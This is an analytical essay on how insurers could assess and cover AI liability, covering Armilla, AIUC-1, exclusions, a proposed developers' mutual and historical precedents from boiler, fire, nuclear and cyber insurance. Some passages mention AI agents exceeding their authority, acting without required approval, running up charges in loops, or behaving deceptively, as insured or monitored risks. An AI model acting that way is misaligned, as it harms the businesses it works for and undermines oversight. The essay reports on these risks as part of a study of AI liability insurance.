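Armilla AI's *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together* lists several sources for the company's underwriting besides its own tests: its databases of AI incidents, lawsuits and regulations, the customer's data, and results from partners that audit or monitor AI systems. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that the underwriting draws on more than 500 evaluations. That is far more than most insurers have seen. These evaluations should show how AI systems tend to fail, but Armilla would need insurance claims to learn which failures cost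 money, and Proeve describes such claims as sparse.

One partner is Eticas, which audits AI systems in use. Its founder, Gemma Galdon-Clavell, argues in an interview with Dawson that testing a model before release is necessary but insufficient, because risks reappear when a company adapts the model or people use it in unplanned ways. Eticas therefore measures a system where it affects people. For language models in education, it has suggested that the rate of undetected harm or drift should stay below 2%. Eticas produces the evidence, Armilla decides how it affects the terms, and the insurers behind Armilla pay the claims.

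Galdon-Clavell says the auditing isn't difficult for a firm with the right mix of social and technical skills. This is an auditor's view of their own trade, but it fits the optimists' claim that people outside the big AI companies can judge products built on their models. Setting the premium is a different problem. Armilla has to decide, without much loss data, whether a 2% rate should cost a school $5,000 or $50,000.

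### A standard, an audit and a policy

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) begins with a written standard, AIUC-1. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman's fund, NFDG. Fortune (2025) reported that the investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. InsurTech Analyst's *InsurTech startup AIUC launches with $15m seed funding* sums up the business as standards, audits and insurance, and repeats a description of AIUC-1 as "SOC-2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is a widely used audit of how technology companies protect their customers' data.

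AIUC writes the requirements. An auditor checks a customer's safeguards, working practices and legal policies against them, and outside testers run the system through standard evaluations. The customer must reach set scores to be certified and repeat the tests every quarter. AIUC then offers liability cover based on the audit results, according to FinTech Global's *AI underwriting firm AIUC raises $15m to boost adoption*. An established insurer carries the risk. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million.

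AIUC's first public customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, says the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations. Given Munich Re's earlier policies, "world's first" is an overstatement unless it refers only to insurance for AI agents.

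Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks. AIUC employs the lead author, though the paper applies the same questions to all four and lists AIUC-1's drawbacks. Their treatment of hallucinations shows how far the four differ:

- AIUC-1 prescribes safeguards, such as filters that check answers against source material, and makes certification depend on outside tests.
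- The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, names hallucinations as a risk and recommends measures, but requires none.
- STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, covers them only through a general rule about checking outputs.
- ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention them.

An underwriter should therefore learn more about an agent's reliability from an AIUC-1 certificate than from an ISO 42001 certificate. AIUC-1 also requires more effort from the customer, because its requirements are stricter and keep changing. It excludes the cloud and model providers that the agent depends on.

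This arrangement may ease the sceptics' worry that an insurer loses business by demanding an expensive examination. A company that sells AI products has a reason to pay for one, because a certificate or an insured guarantee can reassure cautious buyers. Munich Re promotes aiSure as a way to shorten sales negotiations. A dental practice that only uses an AI receptionist doesn't get this benefit, so the cost of assessment is still a problem for such customers.

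### Newer sellers

More companies entered the market in late 2026. Cowbell, a cyber insurance specialist, will sell a separate AI liability policy to US businesses from January 1, 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) says the policy covers an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or exposing data. It can pay for money the agent sent to the wrong person or usage charges it ran up in an endless loop. The article describes the losses in detail but mentions no test that an applicant's agent must pass. Careful wording can make a policy clearer, but Cowbell can't use it to estimate how often an applicant's agent will exceed its authority.

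Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to learn from agents while they work. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions, and put its own money behind the remaining risk. An insurer could learn far more from continuous monitoring than from an annual questionnaire. But $10 million wouldn't pay one full claim at Armilla's limit, so Harbor will need larger backers if it wants to offer comparable cover.

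Other insurers are adding AI to policies they already sell. In September, CFC followed Beazley and added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). This takes less new expertise, because CFC's underwriters presumably know intellectual property disputes well. Snape (2026), in *Does AI need its own insurance market?*, finds that dedicated AI policies are becoming more common, but that much of the exposure is still spread across cyber, professional, directors' and general liability cover. The underwriters of those older policies would need some knowledge of AI too, and most of them work outside specialist firms such as Armilla and AIUC.

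### Getting information from the model providers

Trout and colleagues think insurers will keep using hands-on audits for complex risks but can't audit large numbers of small businesses this way. For small businesses, they want insurers to partner with cloud companies and model providers, which already hold much of the relevant information about their customers. A provider could report which model a business uses, whether it has switched off the content filters, how often the filters block a request and which tools its agents call. Cyber insurers already get comparable information from cloud companies.

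This would help an insurer distinguish between two businesses that use the same model. It would also replace some of the questionnaire answers that customers get wrong. But the insurer would learn about its customers from the companies whose models they use, and would be no better able to judge the models.

### Who covers the frontier developers

The policies described so far are mainly for companies that build products on AI models or use those products. Munich Re offers its copyright cover to providers of generative AI as well as to users, so a frontier developer could presumably apply. But copyright claims are ordinary lawsuits that a good liability underwriter can already assess. None of these sellers advertises cover for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, such as an attack on critical infrastructure that the model helped to plan.

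Trout and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Most of their paper concerns businesses "downstream" of the model providers, and they recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, at least for now. For frontier developers, they sketch other institutions: a mutual owned by the developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe occurs, and government support for the largest losses. Private insurers would cover a first layer of losses. They present these as ideas to explore.

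So the most detailed optimistic account mostly doesn't answer the sceptics' strongest argument. Armilla and AIUC are learning about whether a bank's agent leaks data or makes up a bank policy, which is of little help in estimating the extreme losses that the underlying model could cause. Trout and colleagues name METR and Apollo Research among the organisations that have advanced the testing of dangerous capabilities, but do not describe any insurer using such tests to price a policy.

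*Underwriting the Agent Economy* may be the clearest public link between insurers and people who study frontier models. Nine of its authors belong to The Spark, a consortium whose members include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, researchers at Ben-Gurion University, and people from the investment firm FinTLV Ventures and the company AkinovA. Its other authors include four people from AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity and don't necessarily agree with everything in the paper. The paper shows that the two groups are talking, but that is still far from using an evaluator's report to help set a premium.

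### Whether the methods will converge

In September 2026, Proeve argued in Insurance Thought Leadership that the sellers' approaches "have little in common". Some sellers guarantee performance, some run adversarial tests and some review how a company governs its AI. Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder, uses data on AI lawsuits, which are still few. Corgi adds an AI clause to existing policies.

Some of this variety makes sense, because a missed accuracy target and a discrimination suit are different losses, as Proeve acknowledges, and probably need different methods. But Armilla, AIUC and Testudo all sell liability cover for AI. If the maker of a hiring tool applied to all three, one might look at an audit of the tool's decisions, another at its resistance to attack, and the third at how often similar companies get sued. The maker could look safe on one measure and dangerous on another.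 If it later had a claim, each insurer would have different facts on record, so they couldn't easily pool their experience.

The market is also moving too fast for anyone to be confident about its direction. Proeve expected most cyber specialists, such as Cowbell, to add AI to their cyber policies in the near term. But within two months Cowbell had announced its separate AI policy.

Proeve doesn't think AI liability is impossible to price. It proposes an independent organisation that would turn technical evidence into data an underwriter can use, sitting between insurer and customer much as a credit rating agency sits between lender and borrower. Nobody has built this organisation yet, but it would let an insurer buy the knowledge without employing the testers or asking customers to hand over sensitive records.

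Optimists reply that shared standards can bring the methods together. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their incident data, industry bodies to write common questionnaires and policy wording, and reinsurers to press carriers to recognise good standards. Reinsurers may have the most influence, because carriers depend on them for capacity. Trout and colleagues also argue that insurers gain less from keeping data secret in AI than they did in cyber insurance, because the data go out of date within months. Figures such as hallucination rates are also less sensitive, because they don't help attackers or identify anyone.

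Trout and colleagues do not predict that this will happen. They expect insurers to compete and guard their data by default, and describe coordination as a choice that industry leaders have yet to make. Their target of explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 depends on that choice, and would require the largest limit above, $50 million, to grow at least twentyfold.

Agreeing on a standard will also be hard because the technology changes quickly. ISO and NIST revise their documents over several years, while AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter. A single company can work at that speed much more easily than a committee. The standard that keeps up with the technology may therefore belong to one of the sellers, and its rivals would have to accept a competitor's requirements. Auditors would have to accept them too, and Galdon-Clavell said in March 2026 that no existing standard set the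 kind of benchmarks Eticas needs.

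## The view that insurance can work without closing the gap

An insurer can sell AI cover without knowing much about AI if the contract limits how much it can lose by misjudging the risk. Much of the market already works this way. A more ambitious proposal is for frontier developers to insure one another, so that the people who understand the models also do the underwriting.

### Limits and deductibles

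A limit is the most an insurer will pay under a policy. In the earlier example of 2,000 companies whose agents run on one model, the insurer couldn't tell whether a year's claims, at $5 million each, would cost about $10 million or about $190 million. With a limit of $250,000 per policy, those figures fall to $500,000 and $9.5 million. Even if all 2,000 agents fail at once, the insurer pays $500 million instead of $10 billion. It still knows no more about the model, but it can now afford the claims if its estimate is wrong. A customer with a $5 million loss has to cover the other $4.75 million itself.

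With a deductible, the customer pays the first part of each claim. A company with a $50,000 deductible pays for most of its agent's small mistakes, so it has a reason to fix them even if the insurer never asks about them. Trout cites an objection by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz that a deductible is simply the absence of insurance for that part of the loss. Trout thinks the objection has some merit, but argues that even a small deductible can have a disproportionately large effect on behaviour.

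Low limits leave most of the biggest customers' risk uninsured. Trout and colleagues think the largest business deployments will need limits ten to a hundred times higher than specialist AI policies now offer. CSIS says OpenAI reportedly can't get more than about $300 million of cover, and that Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

### AI mistakes as ordinary service errors

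Some underwriters fit AI into policies they already understand. In Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* (2026), Jeff Kulikowski of the insurer Westfield Specialty says that when a client sells a technology service that includes AI, and the AI makes a mistake that costs the client's customer money, Westfield treats the mistake as a professional service error rather than a product failure. A hallucination can then fall under the same policy wording as a software bug.

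This makes good use of what a professional liability underwriter knows. If a payroll service pays 300 people the wrong amount, the insurer can work out what they are owed without knowing whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a language model made the mistake. But the underwriter still has to estimate how often such mistakes will happen. A payroll firm that replaces its clerks with an AI agent sells the same service with a different error rate, and the agent may repeat one error for every client before anybody notices.

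Westfield doesn't rely on the classification alone. Kulikowski says it has researched the underlying models extensively, and that its underwriters consider how prone a model is to discriminatory outputs. He also sees a "massive benefit" in having a trained person watch for an AI system that exceeds its task or behaves deceptively. Michael von Gablenz, who heads Munich Re's AI insurance team, tells the same magazine that adding questions to the application is not enough, and that his team employs research scientists to measure the risk. Munich Re sells that expertise, so it has an interest in saying this. But von Gablenz seems at least partly right, since even Westfield, which treats AI errors as ordinary ones, has found some technical knowledge useful.

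Large AI losses may soon test the service-error approach. Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, reports an expectation that existing insurance products will absorb a few such losses before AI becomes a separate class of insurance.

### Required controls and rough prices

An insurer can also make safeguards a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. Trout wants AI insurers to "raise the floor" by requiring customers to meet a robust safety standard before they can buy a policy.

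Trout adds that a rough price can do some good even if it doesn't reflect safeguards, because it still affects how much companies use AI. A driver can reduce the risk of a crash by driving more carefully or by driving fewer miles. Suppose an insurer charges $50,000 for every million tasks an agent performs. A company that expects to earn $30,000 from another million tasks will decide against them. But a company that could halve its agent's error rate for $10,000 would get no discount, so the premium gives it no reason to do so.

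Trout thinks competition may push frontier developers to release products faster and more widely than is good for society. A premium that grows with deployment would make them pay now for some of the damage they might cause later.

However, a premium can only reflect losses the policy covers. If a policy has a $50 million limit and excludes catastrophes, its price includes almost nothing for a $10 billion disaster and will do little to discourage one. The low limits and exclusions that protect an insurer that knows little about the risk therefore weaken the deterrent effect Trout wants from rough prices. Rough prices would discourage dangerous deployment much more if insurers had to cover very large losses, as Trout's proposed mandate would require.

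Required controls have a different weakness, because somebody has to know which ones work. Trout suggests that insurers could insist on certain protections against prompt injection. But unless the requirement is specific, a weak filter will satisfy it just as a stronger defence such as CaMeL would. Human oversight is also easier to require than to verify. An underwriter can confirm that an employee approves every payment an agent makes, but an employee who approves 400 payments a day may not be reading them.

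Insurers can't simply reuse the controls they know from cyber insurance either. Erin Kenneally told Cyber Insurance News (2026) that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company, DLTASKOP, aims to sell underwriters evidence about AI risk, so the figure deserves some caution. But a login check plausibly does little when an authorised agent makes a bad decision.

As with the proposed scoring schedule, one competent body could write the requirements for hundreds of underwriters. The expertise gap would then be mostly that body's problem.

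### How far exclusions have spread

The simplest way for an insurer to manage without knowledge of a risk is to exclude it from cover. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for the US market, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes the three that apply to general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. The second removes only the personal and advertising injury cover, and the third applies to products and completed work.

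Insurers took up the forms quickly. The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level filing records by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). An insurer that files in 40 states presumably appears 40 times, so the number of companies is much smaller. CSIS puts it at more than 60 property and casualty insurers in 2026, and cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests to exclude AI.

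These figures show how many insurers may use an exclusion, but not how many policies contain one. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers were still deciding what to do, and their decisions may not be clear until customers renew. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most carriers' policies still didn't mention AI. By November, Lucas (2026) described in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* how exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and said most customers hadn't checked theirs.

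Some exclusions are very broad. Under the widest ISO form, Rosanes explains, a builder who uses AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project, even if people did everything else. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. An insurer needs almost no technical knowledge to write such a clause, but its customers may no longer know what they are buying. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions.

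### What the insurer fails to learn

Trout and colleagues call exclusions a healthy correction, because insurers have been covering AI without charging for it, but they also describe them as "a market exit, with no clear path to re-entry". An insurer that excludes AI pays no AI claims and so has little opportunity to learn why AI systems fail. An insurer that covers AI with low limits can learn more. With 2,000 small AI policies, it will see some claims and can investigate them, so it is in effect paying for information. It will mostly learn about common failures, and little about catastrophes.

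Narrower exclusions preserve more of the cover, but the insurer needs expertise to apply them. Suppose a policy excludes failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend, and an agent emails a confidential contract to the wrong client. The exclusion applies if the model invented the address, but the insurer should pay if the company gave the agent an outdated contact list. Trout and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to tell which happened without proper technical logs. The insurer may therefore have to assess the model to settle a claim, even if it didn't have to when it sold the policy.

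An insurer can therefore protect itself quite well without understanding AI, as long as it covers little of the risk. This may be enough for a small business with modest losses, but it doesn't help a frontier developer that needs billions of dollars of cover for a catastrophe.

### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout proposes that the leading developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures, to cover each other's catastrophes. Lawmakers would push them into it with an insurance mandate. The mandate would apply only to the few frontier companies and only to specific disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Each company would have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover, and the insurer couldn't exclude these disasters.

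Trout contrasts this with a mandate that requires many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Ordinary insurers would compete for that business, put little effort into studying the risk in advance, and learn from claims as they came in. Insurers can't rely on that approach when the first claim might cost $2 billion.

The proposal depends heavily on who may sell the policy. Many large companies, including Google and Microsoft, own a "captive", a subsidiary that insures its parent. Trout would not let developers use captives to meet the mandate, since a captive isn't independent enough to restrain its owner. Traditional insurers probably wouldn't sell enough cover, as Trout expects supply to fail at limits much above $500 million. The developers could then form a mutual. If they didn't, the government could make insurers offer the cover through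 a joint pool, which Trout expects to charge considerably more.

The mutual could get its expertise from its members. Trout suggests that developers occasionally lend it engineers, as nuclear companies do. For example, an OpenAI engineer might spend six months with the mutual's inspectors and help examine how well Anthropic stops people from using its models to make weapons. That engineer would know which tests are easy to run badly and which answers are evasive. The mutual could then use the inspectors' findings to set Anthropic's premium or require changes. Members would also vote for the mutual's board, which would give each some influence over the safety rules its rivals have to follow.

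### Why rivals would care about each other's losses

Suppose five developers share losses equally, and one of them causes $2 billion of damage. Each of the other four pays $400 million. Real shares would vary with each developer's size and risk, but all of them would have money at stake in their rivals' safety.

Developers already have some stake in one another's safety, because an accident at one company could turn the public and regulators against all of them. But each would prefer that the others pay to prevent accidents, which Trout calls a classic free-rider problem. A mutual insurer reduces this problem by making every member contribute to prevention in advance.

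A proposal in Lawfare would create a similar stake through liability law. If a frontier company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies would be jointly liable for the rest. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that companies facing such liability might set up a mutual on their own. It points out that many of the largest US law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete with each other and could buy ordinary insurance.

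Trout is less confident that shared liability would be enough, noting that US nuclear operators already had to share the cost of major accidents but formed an effective mutual only after Three Mile Island. AI developers also have reasons not to act voluntarily. They are racing for market share, their founders tend to be optimistic about risk, and the largest can insure themselves. Even willing companies would have to comply with competition law and learn to trust their competitors. Trout later proposed a gentler approach, in which the government would first endorse a mutual and consider a mandate if that failed.

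### Rivalry, secrets and competition law

The law firms show that competitors can insure one another, but AI developers have more secrets to protect from their rivals. A lawyer who reviews another firm's procedures for avoiding malpractice probably won't learn how to take its clients, whereas an engineer who inspects a rival's unreleased model may learn how the rival trained it, and will still know this after returning to work.

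The mutual could show visiting engineers only the safeguards, but that would hide information that matters for judging the risk. Making the engineers wait before they return to their employers would make volunteers harder to find. The mutual could also leave the most sensitive inspections to permanent staff, but the more it relied on them, the more it would resemble an ordinary specialist insurer that has to hire scarce experts, which it was supposed to avoid.

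Rivalry could also distort the inspections. Members have a commercial reason to find a rival's model unsafe if its release would take their customers. Outsiders might find it hard to tell an honest safety concern from an attempt to delay a competitor.

US competition law leaves room for this kind of cooperation. Trout points out that the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law, though not if they engage in an overt boycott. The mutual therefore couldn't arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer. This would protect new companies from established ones, but a reckless company could also challenge its rejection as arbitrary. Rejection would matter most if insurance were mandatory, because a developer without cover might have to stop work. The mutual would probably find it much easier to raise a dangerous member's premiums than to expel it.

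### Too few members to spread the risk

Five companies can't spread risk the way 10,000 drivers can. If each has a 1% chance a year of causing a $2 billion loss, the mutual should expect losses of $100 million a year. If it collected only that much in premiums, it would need 20 years to save enough for one claim. If it instead charged each member 6–10% of the policy limit a year, the rate mentioned earlier for smaller catastrophe policies, it would raise $2 billion in roughly two to three and a half years. Until then, the mutual would need capital from its members, the right to bill them after a disaster, or reinsurance.

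Trout accepts that pooling isn't very effective for such risks. The main case for the mutual is that companies with so much money at stake would work harder to prevent a disaster. This is a reasonable argument, but it makes the mutual's success depend mostly on the quality of its inspections.

Outside investors could supply more money through catastrophe bonds, though they would want a high return. Some people hope the price of these bonds would also show how dangerous investors think frontier AI is. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because investors know far less than the developers and somebody would still have to assess the risk before issuing the bonds. Raising money outside the industry therefore brings back the expertise gap.

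### Whether members would go easy on each other

Trout reports that scholars agree mutuals tend to be better than investor-owned insurers at preventing losses, and that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective private regulators involve mutuals. This is encouraging, but companies that choose to form a mutual may already be unusually willing to cooperate, and developers that joined because of a mandate might behave differently.

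If the mutual had only a few members, they could easily become lenient with each other. A company that inspects a rival this year may expect the rival to inspect it next year, and both may prefer a short list of findings. Trout argues that the mutual would be independent enough because no single member would control its board, but that wouldn't help if most members wanted weak rules. Trout would also require the insurer to hold a high financial strength rating, which should discourage it from charging too little. But the rating agency would then have to judge whether the premiums were high enough, and it has no obvious way of knowing more about frontier models than insurers do.

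Liability law could give the mutual a further reason to keep standards low. Under a negligence rule, courts often ask whether a company followed its industry's usual practices. If one developer discovers a better safety test and it becomes standard practice, any member that fails to run it is more likely to lose a lawsuit, and the mutual pays. Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry may therefore help careless companies reach the usual standard but have little interest in raising it. Strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, would remove this incentive.

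The members might also all make the same mistake. Trout wants insurers involved partly because start-up founders tend to be overconfident, and engineers on loan from the same companies may share some of that overconfidence. A joint pool run by traditional insurers would be more independent, but those insurers would have to find their own experts to judge the developers.

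## Whether insurers learned earlier technologies

Insurers have covered dangerous new technologies before, often with almost no past claims to learn from. They eventually gained good technical knowledge of steam boilers, electrical equipment and nuclear reactors, though only the boiler insurers developed most of it themselves. People still disagree about whether cyber insurers learned to tell low-risk customers from high-risk ones.

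### Boiler insurers employed inspectors

In the 1850s a steam boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, according to the insurer HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, and most people dismissed the explosions as "acts of God". Members of a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club thought inspections could prevent many of them, and wanted to sell inspection and insurance together. HSB explains that the insurance would give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and would guarantee the quality of the inspection. If an inspector missed a crack, his employer would pay for the explosion. In 1866 some of the members founded Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB), which now belongs to Munich Re.

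The founders had little idea how often boilers failed. They studied the "meager experience" of a few English companies but probably relied mostly on their own judgement, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for the fiftieth anniversary of US boiler insurance. They charged 1% to 1.5% of the sum insured. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 a year, or up to $60 if it ran at higher pressure. Boiler insurers kept pricing by percentage until a manual of rates replaced the practice in 1913.

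Boiler insurers could accept rough prices because an inspector examined each boiler before they covered it. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reports that by April 1869 Hartford had 2,500 boilers under its care and had insured none until the owner put it in good repair. Inspection took about half of all premium income. Fitch reports that inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915 and judged 22,077 of them dangerous. What inspectors learned also changed how boilers were built. HSB's *The Company* says the company's "Hartford Standards" became specifications for design and manufacture.

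Competition doesn't seem to have discouraged this spending in the early years. Hartford had no American rival for 17 years, and its customers wanted the inspections because a factory owner would rather prevent an explosion than be paid for one. If an AI insurer spent the same share of its premiums on assessment, a $50,000 annual premium would pay for $25,000 of testing a year, but a $2,000 premium would pay for only $1,000, which probably wouldn't buy much of an engineer's time.

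After half a century of inspections, boiler insurers still couldn't predict their worst losses. In 1905 an explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Fitch compared forecasting such disasters from past ones to forecasting earthquakes, and recommended the best possible inspections instead. Insurers also avoided some of the most dangerous boilers. Railway locomotives had very heavy losses and mostly ran uninsured, and their explosions seem to have become less common only after the federal government began regulating their design and inspection.

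### Fire insurers paid for a laboratory

The fire insurers covering the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago had to judge miles of new electrical wiring inside buildings faced with jute and plaster. They considered refusing to insure the fair, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories. They hired William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring, and issued the policies partly because of his work. Merrill had studied at MIT when almost nobody in the American electrical industry had that kind of training. He already worked for an association of fire insurers in Boston, which had rejected his proposal to test electrical equipment before it went on sale.

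The Chicago insurers were more receptive. In 1894, Merrill used money from them and some manufacturers to open a laboratory above a fire patrol station, with $350 of equipment (Brady, 2023, *129 Years*). The next year, he and a few assistants carried out 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. The national association of fire insurers began to contribute, and hundreds of companies could use the results without employing their own electrical engineers.

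The laboratory, later called Underwriters Laboratories, published its first standard in 1903. In 1906 it introduced a label for products that met its standards, and it sent inspectors into factories to check that manufacturers were still making the product it had tested. A typical test took about a month in 1916, and about half of the products passed. From 1917 the laboratory relied on manufacturers' fees instead of insurers' contributions. It charged the same whether a product passed or failed, which reduced its incentive to please manufacturers.

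This is the best precedent for the optimists' plan to have one competent body write standards that many underwriters can use. But a laboratory finds only the hazards it tests for. Merrill's first report was on asbestos paper, which he found fireproof but a poor insulator. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work and that of other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos did resist fire, as the tests showed, but its dust later killed people who inhaled it.

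### Nuclear insurers and the one-in-400 estimate

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI, because the possible losses are enormous, there are few customers and serious accidents are rare. American insurers formed pools to cover it in the spring of 1956. One of them soon had 141 member companies, according to *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 then required plants to carry insurance and committed the government to covering the largest losses.

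Trout gives an example of how well these insurers estimated risk. A 1981 analysis of their premiums implied that they expected one serious accident involving core damage in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The Rasmussen Report, a government-commissioned study published in 1975, estimated one in every 20,000. In 1992, a retrospective study based on actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

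For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies an accident every four years and the government's implies one every 200 years. This is a factor of 50, not the two orders of magnitude that Trout describes. The insurers' figure comes from Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a report mainly about how to pay for dismantling old plants. It was published more than two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. If the premiums also dated from after the accident, the insurers' foresight would be much less impressive. Trout and colleagues say the pricing was accurate at least as early as the 1970s.

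A premium that implies one accident in 400 reactor-years doesn't show that the insurers believed that figure, because premiums also cover expenses, profit and often a charge for uncertainty. If those made up half the premium, the insurers' estimate of the accident rate would have been one in 800, still 25 times higher than the government's. So the insurers probably did expect more accidents than the government's experts did. But they may have been cautious because they knew how little they knew, in which case this is an example of insurers coping with an expertise gap without closing it.

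Nuclear insurers' inspections are better evidence of expertise. American Nuclear Insurers, the joint body that now provides the liability cover, inspects each site and can add a surcharge based on what it finds. Engineering reports can move a plant's premium by up to about 40%, according to Trout and colleagues. Trout adds that the inspectors' ratings correlate with the nuclear regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry keeps mostly private. Insurers could have copied the regulator's public findings, but copying a mostly private index would have been harder. This suggests that insurers can tell safer operators from more dangerous ones even when accidents are too rare to show the difference.

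But much of the industry's expertise came from the operators. After Three Mile Island they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which accredits training, pools incident reports and organises inspections by staff from other plants. A mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, gives INPO's findings some force by charging safer plants less. Trout and colleagues credit this arrangement with much better safety and a sharp fall in serious incidents. Government regulation also became stricter after the accident, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the mutual.

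INPO is the model for the proposed developers' mutual, but the comparison has limits. The nuclear mutual arose because operators realised how much of their own property and income was uninsured, whereas the AI version would mainly pay for harm to other people. Most American electricity companies also had regional monopolies at the time, so an engineer who visited another company's reactor wasn't visiting a competitor.

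Better knowledge has made nuclear insurers willing to keep more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. Yet Trout notes that the most cover they offer for one site, adjusted for inflation, has barely increased since 1957.

### Cyber insurers forgot, then bought, their expertise

The first cyber policies appeared in 1997. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) quotes Ty Sagalow, then at the insurer AIG, on how it set its prices. His team treated an attack that shut down a website like a fire. They asked technology executives how often such attacks would happen and how long each would last, and got what Sagalow called "a complete guess".

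Early cyber insurers, like the founders of Hartford Steam Boiler, made up for imprecise pricing with inspections. Hiscox checked the security of its customers and even of their internet providers. AIG gave a 25% discount to companies that passed an outside audit. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best insurers spent up to 30 cents of every premium dollar helping customers avoid losses.

As more insurers entered the market and sold to more customers, they replaced these audits with questionnaires, and customers favoured insurers with the shortest ones. Actuarial Review's *Cyber Challenges* reports that underwriters often got only a company's name and a request for a quote. An underwriter in 2015 may therefore have known less about a typical customer than one in 2000 did. Even so, insurers paid out little in claims for years. Among the biggest US cyber insurers, the median loss ratio (claims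 as a share of premiums) was 23.4% in 2018.

Then ransomware spread, and by 2021 the median had reached 76.9% despite steep price rises. One insurer told researchers that it had overhauled its approach to ransomware in 2020 "from my understanding and not from real data".

Insurers then acquired expertise quickly, mostly by buying or borrowing it. Some handed their underwriting to managing general agents (MGAs) that specialised in security technology, and others bought such firms. These MGAs could scan a customer's systems over the internet using only the customer's email domain. One MGA found that ransomware claims fell by 65% between April and September 2020 after it warned customers about openings that criminals were using. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because it covers six months at one firm and has no comparison group. Insurers have also made agreements with cloud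 companies such as Google, which can confirm whether a customer has switched on a safeguard. Woods and Wolff point out that many insurers with such agreements still send out questionnaires, partly because a scan can't show how well a company manages its security.

Large insurers didn't set up CyberAcuView to pool their data until 2021, 24 years after the first cyber insurance policies. Schwarcz and Wolff think the government could have required companies to report cyber incidents 20 years earlier if regulators hadn't expected insurers to collect the information.

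Security companies already had much of the technical data that insurers lacked, and from 2014 some began to offer guarantees. These guarantees were very narrow. SentinelOne's $1 million guarantee, for example, paid at most $1,000 per infected machine, so a customer needed 1,000 infected machines to collect the full amount. Technical knowledge alone evidently didn't make these companies willing to bear large losses.

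### Did cyber insurers get the price right?

Trout thinks cyber insurers have priced their total losses fairly well. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the US industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which almost nobody had foreseen and which moved people to working from home on poorly protected systems. On this view, insurers can price a danger they recognise even when they have little data on it, and they fail mainly when a danger surprises them.

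The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because Actuarial Review places the turning point in 2019, when the loss ratio had already risen to 44.9%. Some policies had covered ransom payments for years, so insurers had recognised the risk of ransomware but still priced it badly. Loss ratios later improved, but Woods and Wolff say it is too early to know whether this was because insurers had improved their customers' security or because events such as the war in Ukraine had disrupted the criminals.

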